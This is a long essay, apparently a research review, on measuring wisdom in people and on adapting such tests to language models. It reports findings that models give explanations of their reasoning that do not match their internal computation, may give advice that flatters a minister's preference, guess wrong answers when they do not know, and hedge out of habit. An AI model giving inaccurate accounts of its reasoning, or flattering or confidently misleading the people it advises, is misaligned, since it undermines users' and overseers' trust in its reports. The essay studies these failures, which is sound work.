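At least two years after first taking the situated scale, 290 people took it again, and their two scores correlated at 0.48. That is respectable for such a long gap, but people could choose which conflict to describe, and some may have picked a similar one both times. When the researchers had participants describe two different kinds of conflict in one sitting, such as one with a colleague and one with a partner, the correlation was 0.29. How wisely someone handles a dispute at work is therefore a weak predictor of how wisely they will handle one at home.

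In a diary study, *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016) found that the same people reasoned more wisely on some days than on others, and more wisely about social problems than about other kinds.

Most studies of wisdom test people once, but averaging over several events makes scores more reliable. If scores for single events correlate at r, the average of k events has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Brienza and colleagues suggest three events as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and effort. With r at 0.29, three events give a reliability of 0.55, and reaching 0.70, a common minimum for research, takes six.

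### Solomon's paradox

Psychologists have found that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. They call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king whose advice people travelled great distances to hear but whose own household was in disarray. Grossmann and Kross demonstrated it in three experiments with 693 people (*Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, 2014).

The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Paradoxical) Wisdom of Solomon* describes a study in which people in long-term relationships imagined either that their partner had cheated on them or that their best friend's partner had cheated on the friend. They then thought about how the relationship would develop and answered about a dozen questions, such as whether they needed more information and how many different futures they could imagine. Those who thought about the friend scored higher.

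In the next experiment, half of each group immersed themselves in the betrayal and asked, "Why am I feeling this way?" The other half stepped back and used "he" or "she" in the question, even when it was about themselves. People who stepped back from their own betrayal scored as high as those thinking about a friend's. The last experiment used a betrayal by a friend or relative and compared people aged 20 to 40 with people aged 60 to 80. Both age groups showed the same gap between reasoning about their own betrayal and a friend's, and stepping back closed it.

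These results are a reason to ask an outsider for advice. They also mean that a high score on the Berlin test may overstate how wisely participants run their own lives, because its problems are about invented people, and participants reason best with that kind of distance. But the experiments did not test whether distance leads to better choices. Their questions treat looking for a compromise as wise, though someone whose partner has cheated may have good reasons to leave.

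The paradox may also be weaker outside the West. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any gap among Chinese participants, despite a Chinese proverb that the bystander always sees more than the player. Its three studies, with 1,168 people, used the situated scale to compare how people reasoned about their own conflicts and a close friend's. On the five-point scale, Americans scored 0.16 higher for the friend's conflict in one study and 0.25 higher in another, while the Chinese differences were 0.05 and 0.03. One explanation is that many Chinese people regard a close friend as almost part of themselves, so they have less distance from the friend's troubles.

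That explanation is plausible but unproven. The first study tested directly whether the gap differed between the two countries and found no clear difference. Its participants also rated how useful each way of thinking would be, so their scores show what they approved of more than what they did.

In the third study, 321 Chinese adults recalled either something awe-inspiring, such as a magnificent landscape, or an ordinary part of the day before. Those who recalled awe scored higher than the others for a friend's conflict but no higher for their own. Cheng and colleagues had predicted a gap of this kind, but it does not fit easily with the idea that people reason badly about their own problems because they are too wrapped up in themselves. Awe should reduce that self-focus, so one might expect it to help most with their own conflicts.

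### Do high scorers make better decisions?

In one game, Brienza's participants imagined sharing a fishing ground with a partner and chose between a sustainable catch and trawling, which earns the most if the partner holds back. Participants with higher wise reasoning scores were slightly more likely to choose the sustainable catch (0.17). In a second game, participants could take up to 400 chips from a common pot, and the link between scores and restraint was weaker (0.12) and not statistically significant. Nobody won or lost money in either game, so participants gave up nothing by holding back.

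High scorers were also more likely to report trying to solve the problem together with the other person in the conflicts they described (0.24), and less likely to report retaliating (−0.13). This is closer to a real decision, but the same people described both their reasoning and their behaviour in the same quarrel, and no one asked the other person for their account.

There is more research on whether wise people are happier. Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf (2022) reviewed it in *Looking Beyond Linear* and added a study of 155 adults. The answer depends heavily on the type of test. Scores on the Berlin test had little or no relation to life satisfaction and positive feelings in most earlier studies, while scores on Ardelt's questionnaire often correlated with well-being at more than 0.40. This may be partly because cheerful people answer any questionnaire about themselves favourably.

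Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf found a triangular pattern in their own data, in which very wise people were generally high in well-being but many contented people were not wise. This is mildly encouraging, though people may reason better when they feel well. Happiness is also an odd standard for advice to a government, because a minister could close a hospital for bad reasons and still be content.

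Diary entries show a slightly closer link between reasoning and outcomes. In the study by Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, people reported more forgiveness and more positive emotions when they reasoned more wisely about a problem than they usually did. But only a few such links appeared when different people were compared, so those who reasoned more wisely on average were not much better off in these respects than others. A test meant to identify wise advisers would need differences between people to be linked to outcomes.

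The evidence that scores predict good decisions is weak. The correlations are mostly small, many rely on self-reports, and none of these studies checked how a decision turned out for the other people it affected. Researchers could check this in some fields, for example by testing professional mediators and seeing whether the settlements that high scorers negotiate last longer than those of their colleagues.

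## Can tests of human wisdom be used on a language model?

Some tests of human wisdom can be adapted for a language model. Self-report questionnaires make little sense for a model, but it can respond to a written dilemma much as a person does, and raters can score the response. The score is harder to interpret, because the model's training data may have included both the dilemma and the marking scheme, and the model can write in the measured tone that raters associate with wisdom even when its advice is poor.

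### Questionnaires

People taking Brienza's situated scale answer questions about a recent conflict in their own lives, and a language model has had none. If it makes one up, its ratings describe fiction. Ardelt's scale doesn't depend on a particular memory, but respondents need settled habits to report. The same model can be instructed to answer as a cautious civil servant or a reckless gambler, so it is unclear whose habits its answers would describe.

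Researchers have given human questionnaires to language models. *AI Psychometrics*, an early example, used a standard questionnaire on moral values and found that models put more weight on authority, group loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do.

A newer paper with the same main title is more useful here because it tested whether such answers pass the usual validity checks. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, asked four older models from OpenAI and Meta to use a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 13 statements about shopping on Amazon, such as "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon". The answers generally passed. Ratings of statements about the same attitude were closely correlated, ratings for different attitudes were distinct, and the overall pattern resembled the one found in people. The only exception was the oldest Meta model, whose ratings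 of statements about the same attitude were not correlated closely enough.

Li and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that models can reason about human psychology. But the models passed the checks on a questionnaire about their own shopping even though none of them has ever bought anything, so a model could pass the same checks on a wisdom questionnaire without being wise.

The models' answers varied so little, even when the researchers turned up the randomness, that there was almost nothing to correlate. The researchers therefore picked one question and one answer to it at random, and had the model answer the remaining questions with that first answer in view. A program trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow a grumpy first answer with more grumpy answers, so the correlations may largely reflect this consistency.

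### Dilemmas the model may have read

The Berlin problem about a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry and the five criteria for scoring answers to it have been in print for decades. Human participants don't know those criteria, but a model's training data may well include them if it covers a large share of published text.

AI researchers call this contamination, a familiar problem with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they use to compare models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists it among several reasons benchmark scores can mislead, along with wrong answer keys and companies that report only their best results.

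An experiment on moral judgement shows how large the effect of familiar wording can be. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 scenarios from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, to alter the meaning greatly. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions, ten times each.

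On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between about 0.5 and 0.64. Some average ratings show what went wrong:

| Original and reworded scenario | People | Mini version of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.9; 0.5 | −3.9; −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners; rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6; −1.4 | 3.9; 3.8 |
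| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon; running the course to win it | −2.5; 1.2 | −3.8; −3.9 |

The model rated running a marathon to win it about as bad as cheating. Across all 30 scenarios, its ratings of the two versions of each scenario correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. The other three models were somewhat closer to people, at 0.80 to 0.89, and for two of them the difference from people was not statistically clear.

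The experiment shows that a model can match people almost perfectly on published items and still fail on versions that differ by one word. A high score on the published wisdom dilemmas would therefore be weak evidence of wisdom. However, all four models are old by now, and newer ones may well distinguish "wrongfully" from "rightfully". Some of the rewordings are also silly, such as one about an elderly mosquito trying to get a lift.

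The opposite failure also occurs. Kearns cites studies in which performance shifted sharply after researchers paraphrased a question or changed the names in an arithmetic problem. A tester would need to check for both failures. The score should stay about the same if the hospital case is retold with different names and sentences, but the advice should change if the next hospital is ten minutes away instead of 50.

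### What raters reward

Raters can usually take "I might be wrong" as a sign of doubt when a person says it while thinking aloud, but in a model's answer it may be just a habit of style. Length is also a problem, because a long answer has more room to mention another perspective or a possible compromise, and a model can write a long answer as easily as a short one.

Simple automatic scoring makes this worse. Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025), in *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, had 100 people in India think aloud about 13 moral dilemmas shown as drawings, such as what to do with a lost wallet. A program then looked for phrases that the researchers had linked to five components of wisdom. "I might be wrong" and "it depends" counted towards intellectual humility, and "I think" towards reflectiveness. The program divided the number of matches for each component by the length of the answer and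 combined the results using 21 rules.

The scores correlated with two wisdom questionnaires at 0.22 and 0.20. Among the other measures, they correlated most strongly with extraversion, at −0.31, which is a slightly stronger relationship than with either wisdom questionnaire. Kaman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and tested the program only on people. Dividing by length removes the advantage of long answers, but a language model could still get a high humility score by repeating "it depends".

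In the hospital case, a better scheme would have to distinguish between two answers that make the same six claims. Answer A hedges every claim, including the length of the drive ("may be around 50 minutes, though this could vary"). Answer B states plainly what the minister's brief establishes and hedges only where the evidence is weak.

| Claim | Evidence in the brief | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
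| The next hospital is 50 minutes away | Strong | Hedges | States plainly |
| The surgeons operate too rarely to keep up their skills | Strong | Hedges | States plainly |
| The ministry can't fill the nursing posts | Strong | Hedges | States plainly |
| Enough nurses would move to the larger hospital | Weak | Hedges | Hedges |
| The ambulance service would fill its new posts | Weak | Hedges | Hedges |
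| Emergency deaths would not rise | Weak | Hedges | Hedges |

As an illustration, a rater who gives one point per hedge would give answer A six points and answer B three. A rater who gives one point for each claim whose wording fits the evidence would give A three and B six. An answer with no hedges would also get three from the second rater, which seems right, because the minister can't tell which claims to check when an answer hedges everything or nothing. With answer B, the minister knows to find out about the nurses, the ambulance posts and the likely deaths before deciding.

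To score answers this way, the tester has to decide in advance which claims are well supported. The dilemma must therefore contain much more detail than the short problems of the Berlin test, most of which leave the participant to imagine the facts.

Knowing that a machine wrote the answer may also influence raters, and it is hard to hide this from them. In *A moral Turing test*, people judged whether moral justifications came from a person or an AI. They often guessed AI when they saw the word "appropriate", because the older models in the study tended to begin by repeating the question ("Yes, it is appropriate because..."). Newer models have other habits. A tester could remove some of the clues by banning bullet points and limiting all answers to 200 words, which would also stop longer answers from gaining an advantage.

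### Can another model do the scoring?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that scores the answers of people or other models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review of psychological testing of models, describes this approach as common, though researchers still use human raters when they need to follow a test's manual strictly.

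The best evidence that a judge can recognise wise reasoning comes from *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024). The study used 347 Canadian and American adults' accounts of a workplace conflict, which expert coders had marked for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and search for a compromise. The language models tested, including GPT-4, agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. The best models had a median kappa of 0.80, which is strong agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human raters of the Berlin test have often agreed less well, though their agreement was measured differently.

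The judges did somewhat worse on intellectual humility, which matters a great deal in an adviser. The study also used only accounts written by people. An office worker who writes "maybe I misunderstood her" gives a fairly clear sign of humility. A judge scoring AI advice would have to tell useful doubt from habitual hedging, and the study did not test this.

Judges also do less well on some other tasks. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), three people and an automated coder assessed how clearly users had stated their goals in prompts to an AI. The people agreed with one another at kappas of 0.59 to 0.70. The automated coder agreed with one of them at 0.74, but with the other two at only 0.46 and 0.44. If the researchers had checked it against the first person alone, it would have looked as good as a human coder. A separate judge of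 essay quality agreed with human raters at only 0.46 on a similar scale.

The choice of statistic can also make a judge seem to agree with people more than it does. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), a model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step of another model's moral reasoning. Its allocations had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with those of human annotators, where 1 means identical proportions, and the researchers call this agreement moderate. Cosine similarity can be high even when a judge doesn't distinguish between the theories at all. If a person gives the five theories 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points and a judge gives 20 to each, their similarity is 0.82.

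Some precautions are easy to take when language models act as judges. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to classify moral reasoning, and no model judged its own answers. The researchers set the required level of agreement in advance, and when judges disagreed, they used the classification less favourable to their own hypothesis. In a test of wisdom, though, three models trained on similar text and similar human preferences might all rate the same calm, balanced prose highly. So they would also need to agree with careful human raters, particularly on answers that sound wise but give bad advice.

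### What would make a score believable?

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the benchmark has low construct validity. Some more detailed studies suggest that this problem is serious even for abilities much simpler than wisdom.

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tested which abilities ten popular benchmarks depend on by selectively damaging models. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, and wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They used these questions to find the internal numbers that mattered most for each ability, set those numbers (about 1% of the numbers in one part of the model) to zero, and measured how far each benchmark score fell. They expressed the fall as a share of the model's lead over guessing. For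 example, guessing scores 25% on a test with four options, so a model that drops from 80% to 58% has lost 22 of its 55 points above chance, or 0.4.

Every benchmark drew on more than one ability. Scores on a set of school mathematics problems depended most on recalling knowledge and understanding how things in a passage relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. The main results come from one small model, and setting numbers inside it to zero may damage more than the intended ability. Still, if a mathematics test depends so much on reading and memory, a wisdom test could easily depend mostly on how well the model writes.

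General ability is also likely to be mistaken for wisdom. Kearns applied factor analysis, the method Glück's team used on the human wisdom tests, to a large set of public benchmark results. This produced one dominant factor, which appeared to reflect mainly the size of the language model, because bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and the resulting estimates predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a rival method that largely ignored measurement error.

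This affects how we should read agreement between two wisdom tests. Suppose each test correlates at 0.8 with general ability and they have nothing else in common. They would still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, far higher than the 0.25 between Ardelt's scale and the Berlin test in people, but this would not be evidence of wisdom. A tester should therefore compare models of similar general ability, or adjust for it, before counting agreement between tests as a success. It would also help if the tests used very different methods, such as scoring answers to written dilemmas and counting the serious problems that the adviser raises unprompted in a long conversation.

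A score must also mean the same thing for models and people before anyone can use it to compare them. If a minister and a model both score 5 out of 7, the minister may have got the marks for dropping a favourite plan after hearing from the surgeons, and the model for listing considerations. A tester could look for such differences by checking whether models and people with the same total have similar strengths and weaknesses. Schröder and colleagues found a difference of this kind in moral ratings. Separate statistical models for people and for language models fitted their data significantly better than a shared one.

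The most convincing evidence would be that the score predicts behaviour in real conversations. A model that scores well on written dilemmas should also be more likely than lower-scoring models to ask a real official about nurses or roads when the official has not mentioned them. Test questions usually make it obvious that there is a dilemma, but an official who asks for a press release announcing the closure has not asked whether closing the hospital is wise. A model that reasons well when asked to reflect may write the press release without raising that question.

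### How many dilemmas would a test need?

One dilemma is not enough, because a model may do well on hospitals and badly on border disputes. The Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of people's average scores over several conflicts, works for dilemmas too. Suppose scores on any two dilemmas correlate at 0.3, an illustrative figure close to the correlation between people's scores on two conflicts. Nine dilemmas then give a reliability of (9 × 0.3) / (1 + 8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.79, and ten give (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.81, so a tester who wants a reliability of 0.8 needs about ten.

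The ten dilemmas have to be different. Asking about the same hospital ten times evens out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't correct for the model being unusually good or bad at that dilemma. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ from one another. If they are fairly similar, as versions from one company may be, the correlation might be only 0.1, and the test would need 36 dilemmas.

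With ten dilemmas, three wordings of each and five answers to each wording, every model produces 150 answers. Two raters, each scoring every answer, would have to make 300 ratings per model. This workload explains much of the appeal of LLM judges. But if all ten dilemmas reward hedging, the test would measure only hedging, even if its scores were very reliable.

### Does it matter how the model reached its answer?

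Theories of wise reasoning are about how someone thinks. Many models now write out steps before they answer, which resembles a think-aloud test, but those steps may not have produced the answer. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls this "reasoning-shaped text".

Arithmetic is a clear example because researchers can sometimes trace the computation inside the model. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* describes earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to add 36 and 59, the model got the right answer using many internal mechanisms, including one that responded to sums near 92. When asked how it had done this, it described steps that did not match those mechanisms. But it correctly described its steps for a calculation involving a square root. A reader who saw only the two explanations could not tell which was accurate.

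If this can happen with a sum, a model's account of how it weighed a town's needs against a hospital budget deserves some suspicion. The model might favour closing the hospital because the minister leaned that way, but give surgical safety as its reason.

One reply is that people aren't very different from language models. Johnson and colleagues describe two views of human self-knowledge. The first is that people observe and report at least some of their own thinking. The second is that the mind is "flat", so people see what they have decided and infer reasons that would explain it, often wrongly. If the second view is right, psychologists have been scoring partly invented reasons since the first Berlin studies.

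Metacognition does not necessarily require looking inward, either. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* points to research in which people judge their own performance from cues, such as how difficult a word is or where it came in a list they had to memorise. An adviser could similarly become less confident because the minister's brief contains no figures on nurses' plans. This would be a sensible way to manage uncertainty, whether or not the adviser has any insight into its own workings.

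So consistent behaviour may be enough, and a tester can check for it by changing the facts. Suppose nine in ten nurses have said they would move to the larger hospital in one version of the hospital brief, and only one in ten in another. If the model gives the same advice with the same confidence both times, its earlier remark that "we cannot know how many nurses would move" had no bearing on its advice. If it supports closure in the first version and advises delay in the second, the number of nurses evidently matters to its advice, however the model works internally. A tester can also check for flattery by changing only which option the minister seems to prefer.

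This seems a better test of advice than reading the model's reasoning, and a minister doesn't much need to know whether the adviser is wise in some deeper sense. But its results apply only to the kinds of problem that someone has tested. The models in the experiment by Schröder and colleagues behaved like people until the wording changed. Ministers often most want advice in new situations, where it would help to know whether the model is weighing the evidence or repeating a pattern that worked on similar cases.

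### The proposal of Johnson and colleagues

Before suggesting how a test for AI could work, Johnson and colleagues consider two existing approaches. Researchers could take tasks from psychology experiments and change the content while keeping the structure, as they have done for tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. But such tasks usually measure only the final answer and give little context. Experts could instead judge the quality of a model's answers. This suits reasoning better, but requires a way to turn their opinions into numbers. Existing benchmarks of metacognition mostly test calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Calibration is much easier to measure, but only on questions with known answers.

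Johnson and colleagues propose starting from tests of wise reasoning in people. In these tests, a person considers a conflict between people, or a choice between options that have no common scale, and says what should happen next. Testers would write new, detailed versions, give them to AI systems, and score the answers on criteria fixed beforehand. People could do the scoring, or other models could if their scores converge. Some of the problems should be ones an AI system might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. After testing, the researchers see no substitute for real-world experience, and they want AI to be introduced slowly because no test can fully establish wisdom in advance.

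This is a sensible plan, and new dilemmas with preset criteria would deal with some of the worst problems. But it takes up only a few paragraphs of an opinion article, and Johnson and colleagues don't provide any dilemmas or criteria. They also don't say whose scores a model's scores should converge with, or how closely.

Even when the dilemmas are new, a model may have learned from the public criteria that wise answers propose a compromise, and then propose one every time. The test should therefore include cases where compromise is a mistake. For example, if the hospital has enough nurses to run either a safe ward or a safe emergency department, but not both, keeping half of each open would be the worst choice.

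Setting the criteria will be easier for some parts of an answer than for others. Experts with different politics could probably agree that the brief contains no good evidence about nurses' plans, but they may never agree on how much a long drive matters compared with safer surgery. For that part, the criteria could give credit for identifying who would lose from each option and making clear that the minister has to choose between them, but not for favoring a particular option.

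A real-world trial could begin with decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the opening hours of a clinic. Officials would write down their own analysis before consulting the adviser. Independent reviewers could then record whether the adviser raised any serious problems the officials had missed, and whether it raised false alarms. If models with higher test scores found more of these problems and raised fewer false alarms, and general ability could not explain the difference, that would be some evidence that the test measures good judgement.

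## How do language models perform on tests of judgement and advice?

Language models do well on tests of whether experts agree with their advice or prefer it to a colleague's. There is weaker evidence that they know their own limits or adapt their advice to the case. Almost none of these tests were designed to measure wisdom, so each covers only part of it, and several were run on models that have since been replaced.

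### Agreement with experts

For decades, employers have used situational judgement tests, in which people read about an awkward situation, often at work, and pick the best and worst of several responses. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave such a test to five chatbots and 276 people applying to become pilots. The test has 12 situations with four responses each, and scores run from −24 to 24. The answer key came from 109 experts and was not public, so the chatbots could not have memorised it.

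Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten attempts. The pilot applicants averaged 14.2, although such applicants tend to do better on these tests than most people. Microsoft's Copilot and you.com's assistant also scored higher than the applicants, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as them.

In one situation, 59% of the applicants picked the response that the experts considered best, but none of the five chatbots ever did. When the chatbots rated how effective each response would be, they mostly agreed more closely with one another (correlations of 0.81 to 0.98) than with the experts (0.78 to 0.87). All five chatbots are long out of date, but if the same is true of newer models, an official who asks a second chatbot for another opinion may get much the same one.

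Of the Berlin criteria, this test comes closest to measuring procedural knowledge, which is about ways of handling a situation. It is easier than a minister's task because it supplies the options, whereas in the hospital case the best plan may be one nobody has mentioned yet.

Newer tests also assess the reasoning that models write, not only the options they choose. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a checklist of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover, such as who is affected. An LLM judge decides which of these points a model's written answer covers. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68% and 72%.

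Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote ordinary answers, which rarely mention everything a checklist would. They therefore had the models write checklists too. These covered 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' checklists and included many points the philosophers had left out. Some of the original low scores were also due to flaws in the philosophers' criteria, 44% of which broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by about 18 points on average.

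The results support Zhu and Lazar's view that earlier studies underrated the models, at least in noticing what matters morally. But the checklist task may be too easy to separate good advisers from ordinary ones:

| Model | Own checklist | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are small, old models, yet their checklists covered almost as much as GPT-5.4's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have learned most of the relevant moral considerations. But it may also be that any long list of sensible points will match most of a philosopher's list, especially if the judge is lenient.

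The checklists mainly test one part of wise reasoning, which is whether a model considers other perspectives. They don't test whether it can tell which three of 20 considerations should decide the matter. The gap between the two columns suggests that the health minister could try asking the model what a good analysis of a hospital closure should cover before asking for its advice.

### Advice that readers prefer

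In many studies, people rate advice from a model and from a human expert. An early example is *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. People rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'. Zhu and Lazar cite a similar result from Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

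These studies are now out of date, and the comparison with columnists was never very demanding, because a newspaper columnist has limited space and has to entertain readers who don't share the problem.

A much stronger study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), recruited 16 professors who teach contract law at American universities. It used 40 questions of the kind that first-year students ask in office hours. Some were about the content of a case or rule, while others were about invented cases or what the law should be. The professors wrote short answers, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could search the course's casebook. In 2,918 comparisons, the professors then chose which of two answers they would rather give a student, without knowing who had written either.

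The 16 professors preferred a model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and each of them did so more often than not. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as likely to mislead students or hinder learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. The models' lead was about as large on invented cases and policy questions as on questions about what the law is.

The professors varied widely. The weakest won 3% of comparisons with the models, while the best won 51%. Each professor's share of harmful answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%. So the models easily beat the average professor but were only about level with the best one, and a minister choosing an adviser would presumably look for someone better than average.

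The professors compared these models in August 2025. To rank newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used the language model Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, after checking that it usually agreed with the majority of the professors. The Llama judge put Claude Opus 4.7 first and ranked every model above the professors. This ranking is weaker evidence, because no professor compared the newer models' answers and a language model may favour the kind of answers that other models write.

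### Why better ratings don't mean wiser advice

The law study shows some good judgement by the models. When two or more professors saw the same pair of answers, they tended to agree on the better one, and they agreed most on policy questions, where the law supplies no answer. This suggests they were applying a shared professional standard. Longer answers won more often, but the models' answers won more often than their length, structure and tone would predict.

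But developers train many models to win this kind of comparison, so we should expect them to do well at it. The professors know far more about contracts than most raters, but they were also comparing answers, and Salinas and colleagues ranked those answers with the same formula that reward models use.

In the law study, Salinas and colleagues measured how much each answer supported the student's own thinking, partly by counting its question marks. Answers with more of this support won less often, which is a particular worry for advisers. This is only a correlation, and a student with a simple question may just want the answer. But a reply to the health minister made up mainly of questions could easily lose to finished advice, even if the questions were useful.

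Readers' beliefs about who wrote an answer also affect how they rate it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians rated answers to questions from a Swedish newspaper's advice column without knowing whether GPT-4 or an expert had written them. They couldn't tell the two apart, and they rated GPT-4's advice as highly as the experts' or higher. But they gave higher marks for scientific quality and empathy to the answers they believed an expert had written.

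None of these studies followed anyone who took the advice. Their ratings are reasonable evidence that a model writes clearly and knows its subject, which covers the two Berlin criteria that any expert needs. They are much weaker evidence that a model recognises uncertainty, because a reader can like a confident answer without noticing that it should have expressed doubt.

### Knowing when not to answer

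The testing company Artificial Analysis measures one kind of humility directly. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and lets models decline to answer. The company calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't know the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. The rate for GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%, with both models at their highest effort setting. It is only 4% for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

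Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best overall score on the test in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so a model can know a lot and still have a low hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead, but its hallucination rate at maximum effort is about 57%. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It must therefore get about 12% wrong and decline or partially answer the other 9%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it doesn't answer correctly, or about 12 / 21.

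Whether this makes it a worse adviser depends on what a mistake costs. Compare it with an imaginary model that answers only half the questions correctly but has a rate of 4%:

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Declined or partial | 9 | 48 |
| Share of full answers that are wrong | 13% | 4% |

If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining to answer does neither, Fable scores 79 − 12k and the cautious model scores 50 − 2k. Fable is better as long as k is below 2.9. k will be that low for many everyday questions, where an official can check the answer. It is probably higher if the navy is about to intercept a foreign ship and the question is what cargo the ship is carrying.

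It is hard to tell how fast models are improving at this. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But the company removed questions that had become too easy from the test in October, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse. The large differences between companies suggest that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train a model. If most tests give no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will score higher on them than one that admits ignorance.

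Declining to answer is a crude form of metacognition. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, distinguishes two finer abilities. Calibration means matching confidence to accuracy, and discrimination means being more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. A model that says it is 70% sure of every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its stated confidence doesn't help a minister decide which answers to check. Piran cites recent studies of language models that found biases towards both overconfidence and underconfidence.

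These results all concern questions with known answers. The AA-Omniscience test would not detect a model that declines to guess the date of a treaty but predicts with great confidence how many nurses would move.

### Fitting the advice to the case

Wise advice is firm when the facts are clear and tentative when they aren't. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) examined this using 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum where readers vote on the replies. Four inexpensive models also replied to each post. A program compared the wording of their replies with that of the top-voted comment, including how far each leaned towards leaving the partner rather than staying. It also compared them on 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving. Most of these posts involved abuse, infidelity or danger.

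| Lean towards leaving | All posts | Clear-cut posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

In one case, a woman wrote that her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment called this abuse and told her to leave. A model suggested that she talk openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

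All four models did lean further towards leaving on the clear-cut posts than they usually did. The comparison with the commenters is also somewhat unfair to the models, because van Nuenen chose those posts because their comments favoured leaving, which guaranteed a high figure for the humans.

Another comparison avoids this problem. On 891 posts, all four models classified the situation as harmful when asked what kind of problem it was. Their advice on these posts averaged 0.39, compared with 0.28 on posts that none of them classified as harmful. The top comments on the 891 posts averaged 0.64. So the models' advice was only slightly firmer when they had identified harm. They also hedged about nine times as much as the commenters on these posts.

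The commenters may not be right, and van Nuenen doesn't treat them as a standard of good advice. Votes on the forum reward certainty, and readers were most certain when a post matched a familiar story. Controlling behaviour accounted for 28% of the clear-cut posts but only 8% of all posts. The commenters had also heard only one side. Someone with no money or nowhere else to live may have good reasons not to leave at once. The low figures therefore don't prove that the models gave worse advice. The more serious problem is that the models' advice depended so little on their own reading of the situation.

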